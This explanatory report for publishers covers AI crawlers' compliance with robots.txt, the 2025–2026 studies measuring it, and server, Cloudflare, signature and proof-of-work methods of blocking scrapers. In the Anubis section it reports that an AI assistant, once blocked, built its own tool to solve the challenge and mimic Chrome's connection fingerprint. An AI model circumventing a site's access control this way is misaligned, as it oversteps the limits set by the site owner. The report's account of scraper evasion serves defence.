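Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives a figure of 30% for late 2025, and PPC Land gives 15% for 2026. The 2026 figure covers only one type of bot in one region, so the drop isn't evidence of an improvement.

TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time, and that ChatGPT-User did so up to 42% of the time. Digiday describes these figures as shares of all the bots' requests, including requests for pages that any bot was free to fetch, so they don't measure what fraction of refusals the bots ignored.

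Two hypothetical bots can have the same bypass rate even if only one of them ever obeys robots.txt. The first has a list of 100 pages to fetch, of which 42 are forbidden, and fetches all 100. Its bypass rate is 42%, and it ignored every refusal. The second also has a list of 100 pages, of which 60 are forbidden. It skips 31 of the forbidden pages and fetches the other 29, along with the 40 permitted ones. Of the 69 pages it fetched, 29 were forbidden, so its bypass rate is also 42%, although it obeyed about half the refusals.

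The rate can therefore rise without any bot becoming less obedient. If more publishers refuse a bot that never reads robots.txt, more of its requests will count as bypasses. According to Digiday, visits by training crawlers fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by fetchers answering users' questions rose by about 33%. This change in the mix of bots would have raised the overall rate by itself, because fetchers obey less often.

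TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator hasn't promised to obey robots.txt. Many of the bypasses in its 2026 report are therefore consistent with OpenAI's current policy. But most of the bypasses behind the 42% recorded for ChatGPT-User in late 2025 happened while OpenAI still promised to obey robots.txt, because it removed that promise only three weeks before the end of the quarter.

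The overall bypass rate of 13.26% suggests that many bots avoided pages they were asked not to fetch, which fits what Liu and colleagues saw. In June 2025, 73% of a group of TollBit's publishers refused GPTBot and 81% refused CCBot. If those crawlers had ignored robots.txt and visited all the sites equally, most of their requests would have been bypasses. This evidence isn't proof, because sites vary in size and publishers refuse some bots far more often than others.

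TollBit nevertheless reported that crawlers from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon sometimes bypassed refusals, whereas the same companies' main crawlers obeyed on Liu and colleagues' sites. Several things could explain the difference:

- A crawler may be using a saved copy of robots.txt from before the publisher added the refusal.
- Another scraper may be borrowing the crawler's name.
- A company may use one name for both crawling and fetching, as Meta did in Liu and colleagues' tests.
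- The crawler may obey on some sites and not on others.

A low bypass count doesn't show that a bot is well behaved either, since the count can also be low when few sites refuse the bot. In the first half of 2026, only 9% of the European sites in TollBit's data refused Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. ChatGPT-User, which more sites refuse than any other fetcher, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. So did Bytespider and You.com's YouBot.

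TollBit sells a paywall that charges bots for access, so it profits when publishers worry about them. That is a reason for caution about how it presents its numbers. But its method also misses much scraping, because it can attribute a request to an AI company only if the bot identifies itself.

### Scrapers without a name

Many AI products now load pages through an automated browser or an outside scraping service, which looks like an ordinary Chrome user in a site's log. TollBit cites Browserbase, which rents out automated browsers, and Firecrawl, which scrapes pages for customers. Perplexity's Comet browser sends requests from the user's own computer, so they come from a household IP address. TollBit (2026) also compiled an index of scraping companies and notes that many don't follow robots.txt unless the customer asks them to.

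A publisher can't list such a scraper by name in robots.txt. The `*` group would cover it, but only if the scraper read the file.

Even large companies sometimes use crawler names they haven't documented. By mid-2025, TollBit had recorded about 45 million requests from a user agent called "Google", which Google's documentation didn't list. It appeared when someone asked Gemini to search a site, and Cui and colleagues also saw it when they used Gemini's Deep Research feature. The requests came from Google's IP addresses, so the name was probably just missing from the documentation, but publishers had no way to look up what the program did or how to refuse it.

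These differences explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Training crawlers that declare themselves usually obey robots.txt, with Bytespider as the main exception. Whether user-triggered fetchers obey depends on the company and has changed over time. Scrapers that hide their identity mostly don't check the file. An author can therefore expect a robots.txt refusal to prevent most crawling by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own training crawlers, but it offers little protection against a company that buys text from a scraping service.

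### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had refused them. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, and had disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details from the pages.

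Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

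Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken a user's assistant for a crawler. It said it loaded pages to answer users' questions and didn't store them for training. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed millions of Browserbase's requests to Perplexity, which used Browserbase's automated browsers for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

Cloudflare and Perplexity were partly arguing about what robots.txt covers. If it doesn't apply to visits that a user requests, Perplexity broke no rule it accepted by fetching the test pages. But that argument doesn't justify disguising the fetcher, because publishers can't decide whether to admit a fetcher they can't recognise. Outsiders have only the two companies' statements about the number of disguised requests, and both have a commercial interest because Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity depends on access to other people's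 pages.

Earlier evidence gives Cloudflare's complaint some support. In spring 2024, Cui and colleagues asked chatbots for current prices at an online security camera shop that refused all their bots. Perplexity answered 56% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 60%, while services from Cohere and You.com got none right. The correct answers suggest that Perplexity and ChatGPT had access to recent copies of the pages, but the prices could have come through a search engine or from another site that listed them.

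Later evidence is more favourable to Perplexity. In spring 2026, Seiden and colleagues linked its answers to visits by PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but not to any program posing as a browser. Two weeks after the researchers refused all bots on ten test sites, Perplexity had stopped repeating the details they were tracking. The details reappeared after the refusal ended. The sample is small and the method can miss scrapers, so this doesn't show what Perplexity was doing in 2025.

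Perplexity may still index a blocked page's domain, headline and "a brief factual summary" even when PerplexityBot obeys robots.txt, according to a Perplexity help page that TollBit quotes.

### Tracing a chatbot's sources with canary tokens

Server logs can't show which visitor supplied a chatbot's answer. The invented details that Seiden and colleagues varied for each visitor, called canary tokens, can. Suppose a website describes a fictional person called Alice:

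| Visitor | Alice's home town | Alice's favourite dessert |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | New York | Ice cream |
| A program posing as Chrome | Los Angeles | Pie |

If a chatbot later says that Alice comes from Los Angeles and likes pie, the information must have come from the program posing as Chrome. The method works even if the chatbot's operator discloses nothing.

Each of the 20 real test sites contained ten such details. The server treated requests with the same user agent and network as one visitor, and always showed that visitor the same version. The researchers ignored matches on only one detail. Each detail had at least 1,000 possible values, so a chatbot guessing at random would match two of a given visitor's details about once in a million attempts.

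After leaving the sites open for two months, the researchers questioned 22 chatbots and got usable answers from 18. They took ten sites offline and changed robots.txt on the other ten to refuse all bots, then repeated the questions one and two weeks later. Of the 18 chatbots, 12 still returned details from both the offline sites and the sites that refused bots. The researchers credit only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai with responding to both changes.

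The 12 companies may have obeyed robots.txt, since they or the search engines they relied on could have collected the pages during the two months when the sites were open. That is the only plausible explanation for the offline sites, which had nothing left to fetch.

The results for IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova are harder to interpret. All three returned details from sites that refused them but not from sites that were offline. They may have visited the sites again despite the refusal, or used stored copies and checked that each site still existed before repeating its content. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because a returning scraper saw the same details as before.

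TollBit ran a smaller test that could tell stored copies from new visits. Its pages displayed a code that changed every second, so the code in a chatbot's answer showed when the page had been fetched. In mid-2025, ChatGPT reused a copy for about 30 minutes and Gemini for about 15. Claude was still giving the original code when the test ended after 16 days. The pages were open to all crawlers, so the test measured how long copies were reused, not whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. It suggests that publishers who add a refusal should wait at least several weeks before concluding that a chatbot has ignored it.

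The canary tokens also identified which search engines supplied particular chatbots. Claude's answers contained details that the researchers had shown only to Brave's search crawler, while xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen repeated details shown to Googlebot. A publisher might have to leave a search engine entirely to stop it from supplying content to chatbots, which few would accept.

Seiden and colleagues didn't test sites that refused bots from their first day, so their results apply mainly to publishers who start refusing bots after being indexed. They suggest that a longer experiment with the same method could trace text into trained models.

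### Why obedience doesn't keep a text out of a corpus

Even if a crawler obeys robots.txt, a site's text can still enter a training corpus by another route, and many publishers leave one open themselves. Cui and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 582,281 popular sites in April 2024 and compared the rules for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, with those for 11 companies' own crawlers. On 5,880 sites, the file gave CCBot full access and completely refused a company's crawler, or the reverse. Of these, 1,583 refused GPTBot but admitted CCBot. The academic publisher Elsevier, for example, refused both GPTBot and Google-Extended but let Common Crawl copy everything.

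Not all 5,880 conflicts are mistakes. More than half of the sites involved had a full conflict over PetalBot, a Huawei crawler that also serves the company's search engine. Some publishers may have wanted to refuse that crawler while supporting a public archive.

Some sites prohibit AI training in their terms of use but not in robots.txt, and a crawler that follows robots.txt doesn't read the terms. Cui and colleagues identified 108 sites whose terms of use or similar policies prohibited AI training, and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them in FineWeb, the public corpus built from Common Crawl. These pages don't show that CCBot disobeyed robots.txt. Of the 98 sites whose robots.txt files the team checked, 18 gave full access to all 13 of the AI-related bots examined, and none refused all 13. FineWeb also contains pages collected years before most sites mentioned AI training.

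The same team tested whether trained models had memorised text from sites that refused the relevant companies' bots. They selected sentences from those sites that Google Search found almost nowhere else, and asked each model to produce the sentence that came next in the article. They counted a sentence as memorised if the output scored at least 0.83 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, where 1 is a perfect match.

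| Model | Matches among 1,796 sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 112 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 2.5% |
| Command R | 33 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 1.4% |

The four closed models in the table, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services, produced 305 matches in total. The paper's text gives 382 without explaining the difference.

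The evidence is weaker for the closed models than for the open ones, Gemma and Llama. The researchers could steer the open models' choice of words directly, and a similar procedure produced no false matches when they tested it on a model with known training data. With the closed models, they had to use a prompt that listed the words the next sentence must contain. A capable model could sometimes put those words in the right order without having seen the article. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced a sentence from a Pennsylvania news site along with its HTML tags, which suggests memorisation, but the tags may have been among the words supplied.

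Even genuine memorisation wouldn't prove that a crawler had ignored robots.txt. All 1,796 sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot until that August. Publishers could already refuse CCBot, but few did. Of 558 popular sites whose robots.txt files Cui and colleagues tracked, only five mentioned CCBot in the first snapshots from 2023, and another 156 added it by April 2025. For many articles, the publisher probably refused crawlers only after the text had been collected.

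## Refusing crawlers at the server or the delivery network

A publisher who doesn't want to rely on a crawler's cooperation can answer its requests with a short error message instead of the page, usually with the status code 403 ("Forbidden"). The publisher can set this up on the site's own server or through a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which answers the crawler before the request reaches the server. Either way, the difficulty is telling crawlers from readers.

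In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser, then again under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Of the sites they could test, 1,433 (about 17%) admitted the browser but refused the crawlers. Only 35 of these sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt files miss most of this blocking.

### Matching the user agent

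The easiest check looks for a crawler's name in the user agent. On nginx, a common web server, the rule can look like this:

```
map $http_user_agent $unwanted {
    default 0;
    "~*(GPTBot|ClaudeBot|CCBot|Bytespider|Meta-ExternalAgent)" 1;
}

map $uri $refuse {
    default      $unwanted;
    /robots.txt  0;
}

server {
    if ($refuse) { return 403; }
    # the site's other settings
}
```

The first part marks any request whose user agent contains one of the listed names, regardless of capitalization. The second exempts requests for robots.txt, because a crawler that gets a 403 error for that file may treat the whole site as open. The last part refuses all other marked requests.

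Blocking crawlers by user agent doesn't affect readers, since no ordinary browser sends GPTBot as its user agent. It also stops crawlers that ignore robots.txt but identify themselves accurately, as Bytespider did in Liu and colleagues' tests. A scraper can get past the block by sending a browser's user agent. The list of blocked crawlers has to be kept up to date, just like the one in robots.txt.

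Mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot don't belong on the list, because blocking them takes the site out of search. The publisher still needs a control token or the shared preference in robots.txt to refuse training while staying in search.

### Verifying a claimed name

Most sites admit Googlebot, so a scraper has a reason to pose as it. The server can detect this by checking the request's IP address against the operator's published ranges. When Liu and colleagues compared operators, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl published their ranges, but Anthropic and ByteDance didn't.

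Google's crawlers also allow a check by host name. According to PPC Land's *Google updates crawling infrastructure documentation with new technical details*, Googlebot's addresses correspond to names that begin with `crawl-` or `geo-crawl-` and end in `googlebot.com`. The check has three steps:

1. Look up the host name registered for the visitor's IP address.
2. Check that it ends in `.googlebot.com`.
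3. Look up the IP address for that host name and check that it is the visitor's.

The third step is necessary because whoever controls an IP address can register any host name for it, but only Google can make a name under `googlebot.com` point back to that address.

Some owners go further and block all addresses belonging to data centres. This stops many careless scrapers, but also web archives, feed readers and people who use a VPN. The owner then needs a list of exceptions, and may learn what belongs on it only from complaints.

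### Limiting the rate of requests

A rate limit caps how many pages one IP address may load in a given time. Suppose a site has 6,000 pages and allows each address 20 a minute. A scraper working from one address needs five hours to copy the site. If it spreads the work over 2,000 addresses, each loads only three pages and stays well under the limit.

Rate limits therefore protect a small server from overload better than they protect text from training. One slow copy is enough for a corpus.

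The rate limit should count only pages, because a single page can require dozens of images and scripts. Unless the owner allows short bursts, nginx treats a limit of 20 requests a minute as one every three seconds, which would hold up a reader opening several tabs. Universities and mobile networks often put many people behind one IP address, and those people would share a single limit.

The limit should also exempt robots.txt. By default, nginx refuses excess requests with a 503 error, and a search crawler that gets this error for robots.txt has to treat the entire site as off limits.

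### Fingerprinting the connection and the browser

Delivery networks and specialised security services check whether a visitor's software matches its user agent. They take a TLS fingerprint from the Client Hello, the unencrypted message that opens an encrypted connection. This message lists the encryption methods and options the visitor's software supports. A method called JA4 condenses the message's contents and their order into a short code, which a server can compare with the codes of known software.

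Other checks run inside the page. A script collects details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and plug-ins, and looks for combinations that an ordinary computer wouldn't have. Simple scrapers don't run scripts, which also gives them away.

Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well common defences work. Between January and May 2026, they ran nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and sent 12 tools to visit them. The tools ranged from cURL, a basic downloading program, to six web agents, in which a language model operates a browser. To succeed, a web agent had to fill in a form and return a code that the live page had just generated, which it couldn't get from an old copy of the page.

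Some of the agents got through every defence, including Cloudflare's free protections, so a site owner can't count on any of these defences to keep out every agent.

In the same experiment, Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Tools that tried to hide their automation were often easier to spot, probably because altering one detail of a browser can make it inconsistent with the rest. Commercial defences evidently don't yet make full use of these signals, or their makers set them cautiously to avoid blocking human readers.

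The test shows only whether an agent can enter a site, and copying the site takes more than that. An agent that calls a language model at every step is an expensive way to collect millions of pages. But a bulk scraper can drive a real browser without a model, and a real browser's fingerprint is harder to identify as a bot's.

### Signed requests from honest bots

Operators who want sites to recognise their bots also have trouble with user agents and IP addresses. Anyone can copy a bot's user agent. An operator that rents cloud servers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company, and buying a dedicated range is expensive. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an alternative called Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests cryptographically.

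The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address. The bot signs each request with the private key and adds headers giving the signature, its expiry time and the address of the public key. The server or delivery network fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key matching the one published at that address. Another bot can't pass this check by copying the bot's name, and the bot can still be identified if its operator changes servers.

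A signature doesn't show that the bot is well behaved or that the site wants it to visit. The simplest form covers the site's name but not the page, so anyone who intercepts a signed request can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again under another.

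Adoption is still early. The IETF working group on the subject published its first version of the protocol in September 2026, and the protocol isn't yet a standard. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that the company signs only some requests from Google-Agent, one of its user-triggered fetchers, and advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses, host names and user agents. CHEQ, a security company, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and the shop platform Shopify also sign requests. Akamai, a large delivery network, can check the signatures for its customers.

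Most of these bots act for individual users, so Web Bot Auth currently does little for publishers who object to training. It could become more useful if honest crawlers adopted it widely, because sites could then refuse every bot that didn't sign its requests. Scrapers posing as human readers would still have no reason to sign. Small archives and university projects would bear the burden of setting up keys to be admitted.

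### How Cloudflare's controls changed in 2026

Few site owners can maintain fingerprints and address lists themselves. Cloudflare, which handled traffic for 22.7% of websites in May 2026, offers ready-made controls on its free plan.

Cloudflare's original switch, Block AI Bots, was simple to use, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list of crawlers it blocked. Liu and colleagues put a site of their own behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under about 600 crawler names, first with the switch off and then with it on. The switch blocked 17 AI-related names but let through some others, including OpenAI's search crawler and Applebot. Of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare whose setting the researchers could determine, 107 had turned the switch on.

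On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare replaced the single switch with separate controls for Search, Training and Agent (visits on a person's behalf), as Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*. For each purpose, a site owner could allow bots, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with ads.

In the same announcement, Cloudflare warned search companies that from 15 September it would judge a mixed-use crawler by the strictest rule that applied to any of its purposes. A site that blocked Training would have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot too, even if the owner had made that choice years earlier with the old switch. Owners could opt out beforehand. Lee and Becker argued that companies should run a separate crawler for each purpose, so that sites could see why a crawler was visiting.

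Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. Lee, in *Say it once*, introduced a Disallow setting for Training, which would let a mixed-use crawler keep visiting for search if its operator met four conditions:

- The crawler obeys a refusal of training in robots.txt.
- Site owners can keep their pages out of the operator's AI summaries.
- The operator shows owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on search results.
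- The operator can show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

PPC Land observed at the time that no major operator met the third condition. Google had begun to meet the second in June, on the day the UK's competition regulator imposed its first binding requirement on how the company treated publishers. Google's control applied to whole domains, and control over single pages was due in March 2027.

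Lee also announced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's robots.txt rules from its Cloudflare settings and keeps the list of crawlers current. Lee says the rules and settings should match because some crawlers use a mismatch as an excuse to ignore the owner's wishes. New customers get the feature automatically and can turn it off.

Bot Preference Sync adds its rules above the owner's existing ones in robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler combines all the groups that name it and follows `Allow` over an equally specific `Disallow`. If the owner's old file contains `Allow: /` for Google-Extended, that line cancels the new `Disallow: /`. Cloudflare can't block Google-Extended instead, because it is only a robots.txt token and no crawler visits the site under that name. Owners can catch such conflicts by reading the combined file after turning the feature on.

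In the final arrangement, on 15 September, Cloudflare labelled the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft "Accountable" and let them keep visiting sites that disallow training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). It also extended the stricter Block settings to these crawlers, which were previously exempt. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites were blocking training, and Cloudflare turned those blocks into refusals in robots.txt.

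Despite the label, not all three companies comply yet. Google and Apple honour a refusal of training in robots.txt, but Microsoft's support was still pending, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft has since said it will start on 1 February 2027. Until then, a publisher who wants to keep pages out of Microsoft's training must also use Microsoft's older page tags.

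### What each setting does now

The Training control has four settings.

| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted | None |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train | None expected |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages | Pages with ads can drop out |
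| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere | The whole site can drop out |

The Disallow AI Training option suits most publishers who want readers to find them. It enforces the refusal against companies that use a separate crawler for training, and relies on Google, Apple and Microsoft to honor it. The Block option makes sense only for a site that can do without search engines.

The Search and Agent controls keep the three settings from July. A publisher who objects only to training can leave both on Allow. The Agent control can block fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and browsers that an AI system operates for someone, as far as Cloudflare can recognise them.

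A new customer who tells Cloudflare that the site earns money from advertisements gets Disallow as the default for Training. Other new customers start with no blocks, so an author with a personal blog has to choose that setting. Cloudflare's instruction page, *Block AI Bots*, still described the July plan in late September, and anyone following it would have found only three options.

An owner can also make rules for individual crawlers through AI Crawl Control, a dashboard available on every plan. It shows which AI crawlers visit and whether they follow robots.txt. Bot Preference Sync doesn't account for an owner's more complex custom rules, so a publisher that has licensed its work to one AI company may need to turn the feature off and write robots.txt by hand.

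### Charging crawlers for access

A server can also answer a crawler with status code 402 ("Payment Required"). In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private trial of pay per crawl, which let a site set a price and withhold its pages from crawlers that didn't pay. A year later, Cloudflare moved to paying publishers when their work contributes to an AI-generated answer.

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a public test of a new scheme on 30 September. Under the scheme, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payments.

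When publishers charged for crawls, their servers could withhold a page until the crawler paid. Under the new scheme, which pays for answers, publishers depend on AI companies to report their own use accurately. The scheme also does little for authors whose text a model learned in training, because a developer can't readily trace an answer to one page among billions. For now, publishers should treat a 402 response as another way to block crawlers.

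### Where blocking fails

The most damaging mistake is accidentally blocking a search engine. An owner might choose Cloudflare's Block setting, mistakenly believing it still allows Googlebot, or copy a list of unwanted bots that includes Bingbot. Traffic may fall only gradually as pages leave the index, which makes the cause harder to find. Google's Search Console and Bing Webmaster Tools show whether each company's crawler can load a page, so checking both after any change is worthwhile.

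Blocks also turn away some readers. A privacy-minded browser that hides its fonts and plug-ins can look like an automated one, and a reader on a VPN may share an address with a scraper. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of human visits, a site with 50,000 of them a month loses 500. The owner may never hear from those readers, because they can't open the page that gives the contact address. Including an email address in the refusal message would let some of them report the problem.

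Relying on a delivery network to refuse crawlers gives that company a lot of influence. Cloudflare decides which bots count as Search or Training, and it changed its definitions several times in 2026. Customers can now look up the verified bots in a public directory, but the settings also block unverified bots that Cloudflare identifies by its own methods. An outage at the network also takes the site down. The network can also see which pages each reader visits, because it decrypts the traffic.

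Lee and Becker doubt that their system, which rewards bots that identify themselves, will work for people and small services that can't risk being identifiable. If one company's list decides who may crawl a fifth of the web, a new search engine needs that company's approval to compete with Google.

Determined scrapers can avoid most of the signals that blocks rely on. A residential proxy gives them thousands of household addresses. They send only a few requests from each, and blocking one may shut out the people who live there. A scraper that runs a real copy of Chrome has Chrome's connection fingerprint and executes the page's scripts. Some AI assistants work inside the user's own browser, so their requests come from a real person's computer and address.

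Such scraping is still slower and more expensive than sending plain requests from a data centre. A block can discourage a company that wants billions of pages and has no special interest in the site, but is much less likely to deter someone who specifically wants that site.

A scraper that learns the IP address of the site's own server can also bypass the delivery network's checks by requesting pages directly from that server. The owner can prevent this by configuring the server to accept connections only from the delivery network.

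### Checking the log to see whether a block works

Most web servers record each request on one line. These shortened, invented examples show three visits to a site that blocks GPTBot:

```
192.0.2.15 [02/Dec/2026:09:14:03] "GET /robots.txt" 200 412 "GPTBot/1.3"
192.0.2.15 [02/Dec/2026:09:14:05] "GET /essays/tides.html" 403 153 "GPTBot/1.3"
198.51.100.8 [02/Dec/2026:09:20:41] "GET /essays/tides.html" 200 18231 "Chrome/142.0"
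```

Each line gives the visitor's IP address, the time, the file requested, the status code, the size of the response in bytes and the user agent. GPTBot received robots.txt, as it should, but the server refused its request for the essay and sent a 153-byte error message. The third visitor received the whole essay, and you can't tell from this line alone whether it was a person or a scraper.

The status codes to look for are:

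- **200:** the server sent the file.
- **304:** the visitor already had a current copy, so the server sent no text. For a blocked crawler, this means that the block isn't working and that the crawler probably collected the page earlier.
- **402, 403 or 429:** the server refused, because it wanted payment, had a rule against the visitor or had received too many requests.

On a server that uses the usual "combined" log format, this command counts GPTBot's requests by status code, leaving out those for robots.txt:

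```
grep -i "gptbot" access.log | grep -v "robots.txt" | awk '{print $9}' | sort | uniq -c
```

If the block works, every logged request from the blocked bot after the block's starting date should have a refusal code. A search of the logs for the bot's name should cover the full user agent, since many bots begin theirs with the name of a browser. Google-Agent's user agent, for example, lists an Android phone, Chrome and Safari before "Google-Agent".

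When a delivery network does the blocking, refused requests never reach the site's server, so they don't appear in its log. The owner has to look for them in the network's dashboard. For requests that do get through, the server's log may show the network's IP addresses instead of the visitors' unless the owner has configured it to record the originals.

An owner doesn't have to wait for a crawler to visit. Liu and colleagues' method of paired requests works on any site:

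```
curl -s -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code} %{size_download}\n" -A "Mozilla/5.0" https://example.com/essay
curl -s -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code} %{size_download}\n" -A "GPTBot" https://example.com/essay
```

The first request uses a browser's user agent and the second uses a crawler's. A status of 200 for the first and 403 for the second shows that the rule matches the crawler's name. A difference in response size can also indicate a block, because some services send a refusal page with status 200. If both requests fail, the site is probably blocking cURL itself, and the test doesn't show whether it blocks GPTBot.

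This test is unreliable when the site verifies IP addresses, because the site may reject the owner's request as a fake GPTBot and still admit the real one. Only log or dashboard entries for genuine GPTBot visits can confirm the block.

Disguised scrapers are harder to find. Heavy scraping from a single address stands out in a log, but scraping through residential proxies is more likely to appear as a burst of single-page visits from unrelated addresses, often to old pages that few people read. Search engines and social media can send similar bursts of real readers, so before blocking the visitors, the owner should check whether they also loaded the pages' images and style sheets.

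## Proof-of-work challenges, CAPTCHAs and crawler traps

A scraper that passes for an ordinary browser gets through filters based on names, addresses and fingerprints. A site can still make visitors do some work before it sends them a page, or leave worthless pages for scrapers to collect. These measures make copying slower and more expensive but don't prevent it, because the real pages stay public.

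### How a proof-of-work challenge works

A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's browser solve a numerical puzzle. A popular tool for this is Anubis, a free program by Xe Iaso that runs in front of a site's server. Its puzzle uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Changing a single character of the text produces an unrelated string, so the only way to find a hash that begins in a particular way is to keep trying different texts.

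A visit goes like this:

1. The browser requests a page. Anubis checks the user agent and other signs, as Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025) describes, and admits, refuses or challenges the visitor.
2. A challenged visitor receives a short page containing a string of characters and a script.
3. The script adds a number to the end of the string, computes the hash and checks whether it begins with *d* zeros, where *d* is the difficulty. If it doesn't, the script tries another number.
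4. The browser sends the successful number to Anubis, which needs only one hash to check it.
5. Anubis gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests. Pages then load without a new puzzle until the cookie expires, by default after a week.

In *Anubis*, Ormandy works through a real puzzle of difficulty 4. Adding 47224 to the end of the string `5d737f0600ff2dd` gave a hash that began `000043f7`. A short program found 47224 in 0.017 seconds.

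Each hexadecimal digit has one chance in 16 of being zero, so the search takes 16^*d* tries on average. Some visitors are unlucky, and about one in 20 needs more than three times the average. The waiting time also depends heavily on the software. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes about 500,000 tries a second for a script in a browser and 50 million for a program written to run directly on the processor. A Hacker News commenter called semiquaver measured about 100,000 a second in the browser of an iPhone 17. At those speeds, the average times are:

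| Difficulty | Average tries | iPhone browser | Desktop browser | Purpose-built program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.13 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 34 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 8 | 4,294,967,296 | 12 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.4 minutes |

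Ormandy found a default difficulty of 4 in Anubis's code in August 2025, and Zakaria still described 4 as the common default in July 2026. Site owners can vary the difficulty by visitor. The sample settings in the Anubis project's release notes, Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, assign difficulty 2 to an ordinary browser and reserve 4 for the most suspicious visitors.

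### What the puzzle costs a scraper

At a million tries a second, a puzzle of difficulty 4 takes about 0.07 seconds. Solving one for each of a million pages would take a scraper about 18 hours on one processor, which would cost about a dollar to rent. A scraper that keeps its cookies would pay much less, because one solution gives it access to the whole site for a week.

Ormandy estimated that a small cloud computer that Google offers free of charge would need about six minutes to get into every site that used Anubis, solving one puzzle for each. The estimate used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of those sites. Ormandy concluded that the challenge mainly restricts people with little computing power, since AI companies have plenty in their data centres.

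Raising the difficulty makes this imbalance worse. Semiquaver wrote a program that made 200 million tries a second on the same iPhone, about 2,000 times as many as its browser. A difficulty-6 puzzle that took the browser three minutes would take that program less than a tenth of a second. No setting can significantly slow a scraper with such a program and still be tolerable for someone reading on a phone.

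Writing the program is no longer much of an obstacle either. When Anubis stopped Zakaria's AI assistant from reading a Linux mailing list, the assistant built a tool that solves the puzzle, or opens a real browser if that fails. The tool also imitates Chrome's TLS fingerprint.

The best reply to these objections is that the puzzle doesn't have to take much computation. Many scrapers download HTML without running scripts or keeping cookies, so they fail even the easiest puzzle. Their operators could switch to automated browsers, but a browser uses far more memory and processor time per page than a simple downloader, and rewriting a scraper for one small site may not be worth the effort.

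The owner of a site called Glade Art built a tar pit, a set of worthless pages meant to occupy scrapers. It was receiving several hundred thousand requests a day when the owner put the proof-of-work tool Anubis in front of it at difficulty 1, which takes 16 hashes on average to solve. Within 24 hours, requests had fallen to about 11, according to a March 2026 Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage. Sixteen hashes take almost no computation, so the bots must have left because they couldn't or didn't run the challenge's script. This is only one site, though, and its pages contained nothing a scraper's operator would want.

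### What happened to traffic on real sites

Traffic to Journal.fi and Edition.fi, two academic publishing services, fell by 60% to 70% after they installed Anubis, according to a forum reply to *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. No reader reported being blocked over a few months, which is encouraging, but readers who give up don't always complain. The drop also makes the services' usage statistics hard to interpret, because the earlier figures evidently included many bots.

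Proof-of-work challenges have worked less well for sites that scrapers particularly want. Konstantin Ryabitsev helps run kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code. He reported that bots were solving puzzles of difficulty 5, and that only "extremely patient people" could use the site at difficulty 6. He later wrote that Anubis and some analysis of odd-looking requests were stopping about 45% of all requests.

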